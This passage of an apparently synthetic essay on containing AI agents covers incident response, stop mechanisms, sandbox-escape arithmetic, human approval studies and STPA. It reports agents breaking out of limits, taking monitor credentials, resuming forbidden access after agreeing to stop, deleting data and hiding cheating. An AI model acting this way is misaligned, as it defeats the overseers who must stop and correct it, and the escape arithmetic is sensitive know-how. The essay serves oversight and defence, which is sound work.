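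Responders can start before they know whether an attacker directed the agent, because the first steps are the same either way. They should stop the agent, cancel its passwords and save the evidence. The classification matters later, when the company decides whether to retrain the model or filter its inputs. It depends on what directed the agent, not on the agent's intentions, so responders may be able to determine it from the saved inputs. But finding a planted instruction is much easier than showing that there was none among millions of tokens, and some incidents will never be reliably classified.

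Excluding prompt injection is harder to defend, because it gives a company that prefers to blame an outsider a reason to look for a hostile sentence in the agent's input. The exclusion does make sense for counting causes. An attack through planted text already counts as a cybersecurity incident, and mixing the two kinds of incident would hide how often agents exceed their limits without an attacker. But the exclusion shouldn't decide how urgently a company responds, and the agencies don't suggest that it should.

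In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026), an executive at the security company Mitiga, argues that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The agencies do ask developers to notify everyone whose systems their agents compromised, even those who were not the final target, and to share timelines and transcripts with the victims' responders. They also ask developers to provide a channel for outsiders to report incidents.

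These measures help only after somebody has identified the developer. Hugging Face, for example, would not have known which developer's channel to use. A victim in that position has to rely on ordinary incident response, for which NIST already publishes a guide, and on the developer noticing what its own agents are doing.

Companies that only use agents get little from the guidance. The agencies say the practices may apply to them, but a firm like PocketOS cannot preserve the weights of an Anthropic model. David Soto, security chief at Trellix, described the government's efforts on agents in business as "barely starting" in IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?*.

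NIST also plans recommendations on agents and a separate report on monitoring deployed systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Participants at a NIST workshop in May warned that isolating one machine may not contain an agent that can reach other services. They suggested containing the agent through its permissions, so that cancelling them would stop it everywhere at once.

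All ten practices are voluntary, but the National Law Review expects courts, insurers and customers to use them as a benchmark for reasonable conduct, and advises companies to prepare for that. If this happens, a company that restarts its agents without checking their containment may have to explain the decision in a lawsuit.

### The joint guidance of May 2026

*Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services* had given deployers more direct advice five months earlier. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May as the joint work of six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The May guidance had already informed designers and deployers about the risks of agents, although the National Law Review calls the October document the first government effort to do so.

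The Australian cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and its partners tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. A person should approve any action where a mistake would do serious harm, such as deleting critical records. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

The May guidance covers attacks and unexpected behaviour together, so it applies to Cline as well as Replit. It advises organisations to manage both within their existing security programmes and, until standards mature, to prioritise "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

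Following this advice would have protected both Lemkin and Crane, but it would also rule out many of the jobs companies buy agents to do. An agent that must wait for approval before every payment saves an accounts department less time than one that pays the bills overnight.

### The European rules

The EU AI Act is binding law, but its rules on oversight apply only to systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or in running critical infrastructure. A person must be able to interrupt such a system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. An ordinary coding agent like Lemkin's or Crane's would probably not count as high-risk.

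These duties do not apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for others.

The Act defines a serious incident by the harm it leads to, which can be death or serious damage to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers of high-risk systems have to report such incidents to the authorities. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents.

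OpenAI's agents caused an incident under the American definition when they took over the package store, but at that point they had not caused the serious harm that the European definition requires. A company that reported only serious incidents could therefore report nothing while its agents were still inside its own network, when a warning would help outsiders most. The European definition, however, does not require an agent or a breach of an operator's limits, so it also covers a system that does serious harm while working exactly as its operator intended.

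### A legal duty to keep agents stoppable

Perez argues that the law should require companies to maintain the ability to stop an agent at every point where somebody could halt it. He uses an accident at a railway station near Boston in February 2026 to show that a stop button alone is not enough. A man was caught at the bottom of an escalator, and other passengers walked past for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button. The man died ten days later.

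OpenAI's staff had a similar problem on 27 June, when they could have stopped the test run but saw no need to. Perez therefore wants the law to settle who may order a stop, what evidence justifies it and whose knowledge counts, as well as whether the stop mechanism works. The EU's stop-button rule leaves most of these questions open and does not define a "safe state". If somebody halts an agent halfway through moving a company's records, for example, some records may be duplicated and others lost.

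He surveyed forty legal and policy instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Seven contained binding requirements to stop a system, and none fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when the system could run again. The US agencies published detailed but voluntary advice on what to preserve and when to restart less than two weeks after the date on his paper.

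Perez also proposes a right for authorities and independent evaluators to see the evidence, and an emergency power to order a stop at the infrastructure level, carried out, for instance, by a company that supplies the computers. The emergency power is more contentious. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The company argued that the weakness that prompted the order was narrow and already known, and restored access in stages, finishing in July.

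That episode supports Perez's call for clear rules, but it also shows how much harm a mistaken or overly broad stop could do. A duty to maintain the ability to stop an agent carries less of this risk, because it doesn't give anyone new power to interrupt other people's systems. Regulators could test this ability by asking a developer to halt a harmless agent, along with every copy and helper it had started, and timing how long this took.

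## How safety analysis changes when the system chooses its own next step

A safety analysis needs to include the time it takes to halt an agent. Engineers usually start with the rate at which protections fail, but standard calculations based on that rate can mislead when an agent is able to look for gaps in those protections.

### Two barriers

Suppose a chemical plant has two valves that should each close when the pressure gets too high. Each valve fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. If the failures are independent, both valves fail together once in a million times (1/1,000 × 1/1,000). This is why engineers often add a second barrier instead of trying to perfect the first.

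But the valves may share a weakness, such as grease from the same bad batch. If a tenth of each valve's failures come from a cause that disables both, both valves will fail together about once in 10,000 demands (1/10 × 1/1,000). Independent failures add less than one in a million. The second valve still makes an accident ten times rarer, but an engineer who assumed independence would underestimate the risk by a factor of a hundred.

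Software barriers often fail from a shared cause too. CrowdStrike's checking program approved the faulty file because its programmers had made the same wrong assumption about the sensor as the people who wrote the file's definition.

### When an agent searches for the gap

An agent may respond to a blocked route by trying another, whereas gas in a pipe does not try a different valve when one is closed. An operator may also run many agents at once.

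Suppose 1,200 agents, about as many as used OpenAI's message board, each try once to escape a sandbox, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a gap. The chance that they all fail is 0.999^1,200, or about 30%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 70%.

On average, 1.2 of these attempts succeed if the agents work separately. If they try one after another, and the first to succeed tells all the others how, every later attempt succeeds as well and the average rises to about 500.

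A second barrier also loses much of its value if agents can save their progress. If each attempt has to get through two such barriers in one go, the chance that any of 1,200 attempts succeeds is 0.12%. But if the agents can keep what they gained at the first barrier, such as a password, and then make another 1,200 attempts on the second, the chance is about 49%. This strongly supports the US agencies' advice to use each computing environment only once, since a fresh environment removes the saved progress.

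These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured a 1 in 1,000 chance for any real sandbox. They assume that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Copies of one model tend to try the same things, so 1,200 attempts may amount to only 100 different ones, which would reduce the chance of at least one success from 70% to about 10%.

The 1 in 1,000 figure could also be an average across very different sandboxes. Suppose 99 sandboxes in 100 have no gap that an agent could find, and in the remaining one each attempt has a 1 in 10 chance of success. The average is still 1 in 1,000, but the chance that any of 1,200 attempts on a randomly chosen sandbox succeeds is only 1%. The prompt injection results for Claude Opus 4.5 showed a roughly similar pattern. An operator can find out which case applies by testing the same sandbox many times, as well as testing many sandboxes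 once.

Published safety tests can't easily supply the missing number. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, ran twelve models through four tests and compared the rankings. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), agreement between the rankings was 0.10. Some disagreement is natural because the tests covered different risks, but agreement this low means that a good result on one test is weak evidence of how an agent will do on another.

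### Stopping as a race

The number of actions an agent takes before people stop it is its rate of action multiplied by the time they need to notice a problem, decide what to do and halt the agent.

Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions over roughly 4.5 days, or about 163 an hour. Agents working at that rate would take about 3,900 actions during a total delay of 24 hours. If 0.8% of these were irreversible, that would be about 31 actions.

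The 0.8% comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), in which a Claude model classified 998,481 tool calls from the company's customers. The model counted emailing a customer, for example, as irreversible. The share is small, but at that rate a job with 250 tool calls would include two irreversible ones on average.

That share is probably too low for a break-in. Almost half of the calls in Anthropic's sample were for software engineering, where people can usually undo an edit. Intruders spend much of their time reading and copying other people's data, which nobody can undo. The table therefore adds an assumed share of 10% for comparison.

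| Total delay | Actions before the stop | Irreversible at 0.8% | Irreversible at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 3,900 | 31 | 390 |
| 1 hour | 163 | 1.3 | 16 |
| 5 minutes | 14 | 0.1 | 1.4 |

The calculation assumes a steady pace, but agents often work in bursts, and an agent that starts helpers speeds up during the delay. Operators can take the simple precaution of limiting actions per hour. Halving the rate protects as much as halving the delay.

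For payments, the irreversible share may be close to 100%. In *When the agent escapes*, Dandotia, who runs a software company, describes a January 2026 attack on Step Finance, a platform for managing cryptocurrency. Attackers took over executives' devices, and the platform's trading agents had permission to move large sums without a person's approval. According to Dandotia, the agents moved about $27 million before anyone could intervene. Step Finance recovered about $4.7 million and closed down. An agent acting on its own mistake would leave people just as little time to intervene.

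The formula fits conventional software equally well. Knight Capital's staff noticed their problem almost immediately, so they spent most of the 45-minute delay working out what to do. In several of the agent incidents, most of the delay came before anyone noticed the problem, so a faster stop button would have made little difference.

### How well people approve actions

Asking a person to approve each action removes the delay if the person refuses the right ones. But many users don't want to be asked. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code, its coding agent, let it run without any approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users who had completed 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

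Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, but the higher rate doesn't show that experienced users caught dangerous actions. Users mostly interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections, or because the agent was slow or doing too much.

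Across Anthropic's customers, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a person involved in some way. The company treats this as an upper bound because the model that classified the calls sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. A person appeared to be involved in 67% of calls in the most complex tasks, where mistakes are harder to spot, compared with 87% in the simplest.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the high rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. To measure how well people judge requests, researchers need to include some that people should refuse, as two experiments did in 2026.

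In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the task, such as permanently deleting an old work timesheet. Participants who decided on every action separately approved 96 of 238 requests for these seven actions, or 40%. One of the seven was a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of 34 people allowed and many users would welcome. Without it, the figure is 32%.

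Another group first wrote standing rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about. They saw about 11 prompts each instead of 18, so prompt fatigue can't easily explain the worse result. Perhaps people relaxed because they had set the rules themselves. Yan added participants to this group after random assignment had ended, which makes the comparison less certain.

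In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) studied requests that look harmless on their own. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called "report.csv" and some steps later asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the tool, and the file name looks ordinary. A person could see the problem only by connecting the file with the earlier step.

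Eighty volunteers made 960 decisions about requests like this, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 16 seconds |
| The description and the exact details of the command | 43.3% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 39 seconds |
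| The same facts, with a statement of what the file contained and where it would go | 24.2% | 33 seconds |

Better information helped a lot, although the difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. Participants using the best screen also refused slightly more legitimate requests. In ordinary work, far fewer than half of requests are unsafe, so an employee who sees one bad request a month would probably be less alert than these volunteers.

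Both experiments lasted about 20 minutes or less. Hospitals have studied the effects of repeated alerts over much longer periods. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviews 48 studies of alerts, 30 of which found mainly negative effects. Staff who received many false alarms began to ignore alarms, including some that could have signalled a patient getting worse, and sometimes turned alarms off. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two possible causes of alert fatigue: overload from too much information and desensitisation from seeing the same alert repeatedly. Clearer prompts may reduce overload, but reducing desensitisation probably requires fewer prompts.

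*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found the same problems in reports of agents damaging people's files. User review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of those 105, users had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt did not show what the command would do to the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script can contain anything.

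A person who approves a quarter of unsafe requests fails as a barrier 250 times in 1,000, compared with once for the valve. That person is still useful protection, because they stop three unsafe actions out of four. A second approver who sees the same uninformative prompt adds much less protection than one whose mistakes are independent of the first's.

An approval rule that exists only in an agent's instructions can also be lost. When the record of a task becomes too long for the model, the software may replace it with a summary. Li and colleagues warn that this summary can leave out an instruction such as "confirm before acting", even without an attacker.

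### Accidents with no broken part

In September 1993, an Airbus A320 crashed while landing in Warsaw, killing two people. Its software checked for two signs that the plane was on the ground: a load of at least 6.3 tons on each main landing gear leg, and wheels turning at 72 knots or more. But the plane landed on one side first because of a crosswind, and its wheels slid on the wet runway. The software, which "operated exactly as designed" (Thomas, 2018), kept the reverse thrusters from working for nine seconds.

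A calculation based on failure rates would miss this accident, because no part failed. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed an accident model that covers such cases and describes it in *Engineering a Safer World*. The model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats accidents as the result of inadequate control over how components behave and interact, whether or not a part breaks.

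The model describes a system as a set of control loops. In Thomas's *STPA intro* (2018), a controller gives commands to a process and receives feedback from it. The controller has a process model, meaning its beliefs about the state of the process, and a control algorithm that turns those beliefs into commands. In Warsaw the software followed its algorithm correctly, but its process model wrongly represented the plane as still in the air.

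System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) applies this model, and Leveson and Thomas teach it to engineers in *STPA Handbook* (2018). An analyst names the losses to prevent, draws the control loops, lists the unsafe control actions in each loop and works out how each could happen. Thomas's *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis STPA* (2013) gives four kinds of unsafe control action. The table shows them for the agent that cleans up a shared drive. The operator controls the agent and the agent controls the drive, so there are two loops to examine.

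| Kind of unsafe control action | Agent controlling the drive | Operator controlling the agent |
|---|---|---|
| A necessary action is missing | Does not check who uses a folder | Does not stop the agent when it leaves its assigned folders |
| An unsafe action occurs | Deletes a folder that accounting still uses | Approves a deletion without knowing what the folder holds |
| An action comes too early or too late | Deletes old files before the nightly backup runs | Stops the agent after the deletion |
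| An action ends too soon or lasts too long | Keeps deleting after it has freed enough space | Ends a suspension before anyone knows what went wrong |

Each entry suggests a constraint. For example, the file server could refuse to delete any folder that somebody opened in the past month or that has no current backup. That rule would have saved "old_exports" even if nobody knew why the model thought the folder was unused. OpenAI's two-day halt in July 2026 is an example of the last entry in the operator's column, because the company restarted its tests before it understood why the agents were attacking the package store.

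The distinction between beliefs and algorithm also helps explain why Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package. Its conclusion that the internet was simulated looks like a faulty process model, but the fault also lay in how it turned its beliefs into actions. In Anthropic's replays, stronger evidence that the internet was real hardly changed how often the model went ahead. Better feedback alone would therefore not fix the problem.

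STPA works less well for agents when the analyst has to list the possible commands. A valve can open or close, but an agent with a command line can do almost anything the computer can. Agents may also change the control loops. OpenAI's agents appointed project owners and gave one another vetoes, and no analyst would have put these in a diagram beforehand. It is more practical to start with the losses and place constraints at points that every route to them must pass through, such as the file server, the network connection or the payment system. STPA also gives no probabilities, so an operator with a limited budget still has to judge which constraint to build first.

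### Autonomy levels and causes of incidents

Researchers have also made frameworks specifically for AI agents. Su and colleagues sort agents into five levels of autonomy and describe the risks that each level adds.

| Level | What the agent can do | Added risks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Follows fixed scripts, with no memory | Few |
| 2 | Remembers a little and plans within a task, as Siri and Alexa do | Prompt injection, ambiguous requests |
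| 3 | Pursues a goal through tools and adjusts its plan | Misuse of tools, poisoned memory, instability over long tasks |
| 4 | Reviews its past work and coordinates with other agents | Reward hacking, errors that reinforce themselves |
| 5 | Works independently in any field with lasting goals | Cooperation that hides other goals, self-replication |

A separate matrix in the survey compares traditional AI, stand-alone language models and agents in six respects, including their goals, their effects on the outside world and the resources they control. The risk is greatest for agents in all six.

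The levels are a reasonable guide to what kinds of failure to expect, but a poor guide to how much damage they will do. Knight's router followed fixed rules and would belong at the bottom of the scale, and Cline's sorting agent had a narrow job, yet the effects of both spread widely. The damage depended mainly on what the software could reach. Anthropic points out that autonomy also depends on the product and on how users supervise it, so it isn't a fixed property of a model. A coding agent has more autonomy once its user switches off the approval prompts, so it makes more sense to assign a level to a deployment than to a product.

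*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) works backwards from an incident to its causes, which it sorts into three groups. It borrows from methods that aviation investigators use to trace an accident from a pilot's mistake to the organisation behind it. The deletion of PocketOS's data shows how the three groups fit together.

- System factors come from the agent's development and design, such as its training, its standing instructions and the software around the model. Cursor's instructions told the agent to avoid destructive commands, but nothing enforced them.
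- Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information available. A login did not match, and a token in an unrelated file could delete storage.
- Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent takes in information, understands it, decides or acts. By its own account, which is weak evidence, the agent guessed that the deletion would affect only the test copy.

After an incident, identifying the causes is more useful than knowing the agent's level of autonomy, because different people can fix each cause. PocketOS could have restricted the token without waiting for Anthropic to improve the model. Ezell and colleagues also list what investigators need, including activity logs, details of the system and its tools, and the agent's written reasoning. They caution that training can make the reasoning less reliable as evidence. In an experiment they cite, penalising a model for reasoning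 about how to cheat could lead it to hide the cheating instead of stopping.

In STPA's final step, the analyst asks how each unsafe action could come about, and the framework can supply explanations. It doesn't give operators a way to estimate how likely the next incident is.

### Is the problem new?

Many security engineers think the incidents of 2026 require better use of familiar methods. Dandotia reports that Dan Guido of the security company Trail of Bits called the Hugging Face break-in "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". Security engineers expect an attacker to look for the weakest point and try again, so they don't normally estimate the chance of a break-in by multiplying random failure rates. They also plan for insiders, who already have a password. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has argued that companies should treat AI systems with access to sensitive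 data as potential insiders, according to The New Indian Express' *The urgency for a large, well-armed AI defence force*.

SecureWorld's *AI Agents Don't Have to Follow Directions* gives the example of employees who used to change a file's extension to get round a ban on sharing it. Well-run companies responded by checking the action, whatever the employee intended, and by providing an approved way to share files. Anthropic's experiments give some support to offering agents an approved alternative too, since its model gave up an impossible task once it had a command for doing so.

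These engineers are right that a company prepared for a dishonest administrator already has most of the tools it needs. Safety engineers knew long before language models that accidents can happen without faults.

SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes that earlier autonomous systems followed known rules, while current agents may respond differently to the same input. ISACA's *Managing malevolent AI agents* concludes that if agents can adapt and get round constraints, one-off approval of a system "breaks down completely". This goes too far. One test can't establish how an agent will always behave, but companies can still verify in advance the limits that hold however the agent adapts, such as a server that blocks all deletions, as long as they check them again when the system changes.

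A more important difference is that the agent's owner puts it there. A burglar has to find a way in, pay for tools and risk prison, whereas an agent is given computing time, a login and a task, and the threat of prison doesn't deter software. But the owner can also switch the agent off and investigate it more thoroughly than any company can investigate a dishonest employee. The owner can read the agent's written reasoning and replay its decisions hundreds of times with one detail changed, as Anthropic did.

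Copies of a model also behave more alike than people do. If 1,200 employees were breaking into another company and each independently had a 1% chance of reporting it, someone would almost certainly report it. Among roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, METR found a handful that considered raising the alarm and none that told a person. Like valves with the same bad grease, the agents could all fail for the same reason, so they were not independent safeguards against one another.

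Agents also tend to use similar methods. India's computer emergency response team, CERT-In, described incidents in which AI developers' models had entered Indian organisations' systems during research and testing. According to The New Indian Express, agents in separate operations found and used the same exposed credentials again. This similarity makes their behaviour easier to predict, and replacing one exposed password may stop many agents at once. But when one agent finds a weakness, others are likely to find and use it too, even if they never exchange messages.

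Closing a route does not remove the behaviour that led an agent to use it. This is true of human attackers too, but a company doesn't usually let a known attacker back in, whereas an operator often restarts the same model. Hindustan Times' *AI security needs to get much more robust* describes an OpenAI agent that agreed to stay out of unauthorised databases when a researcher told it to, then resumed its outside activity. The agent's agreement was only text, like Lemkin's code freeze. To change the behaviour, a developer has to change the model, its instructions or its task, and then test whether the change worked.

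### Containment without detection

After the incidents of summer 2026, AI companies quickly tightened their sandboxes. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that people can't contain or control what they can't see, and that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with the agents' capabilities.

The search calculation supports her. Making the barrier ten times stronger reduces the chance of at least one success from 70% to about 11%. Keeping the same barrier but stopping the agents after 100 failed attempts reduces it to about 10%. Early detection can therefore reduce the risk as much as a much better sandbox, and it also works against gaps that the sandbox's designers don't know about.

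Conversely, perfect containment would make detection unnecessary. A hacking test on machines with no outside connection comes close to this. But a company whose agent has to send emails and pay suppliers can't contain it so completely, because any limit that allows the useful actions will also allow some harmful ones.

Victims can't be relied on to detect the agents. In the Indian cases, none of the affected organisations seems to have noticed them, and The New Indian Express reports that the developers found every case through their own reviews. The monitor must also be out of the agents' reach. When OpenAI's agents regained administrator rights in July, they also obtained the credentials for a security monitoring tool, according to *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire* in The New Indian Express.

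Monitors should count failed attempts as well as successful ones. A hundred refused requests to a package store cause no damage, so an operator who looks only for damage will ignore them, even though they may be the only warning before an attempt succeeds.
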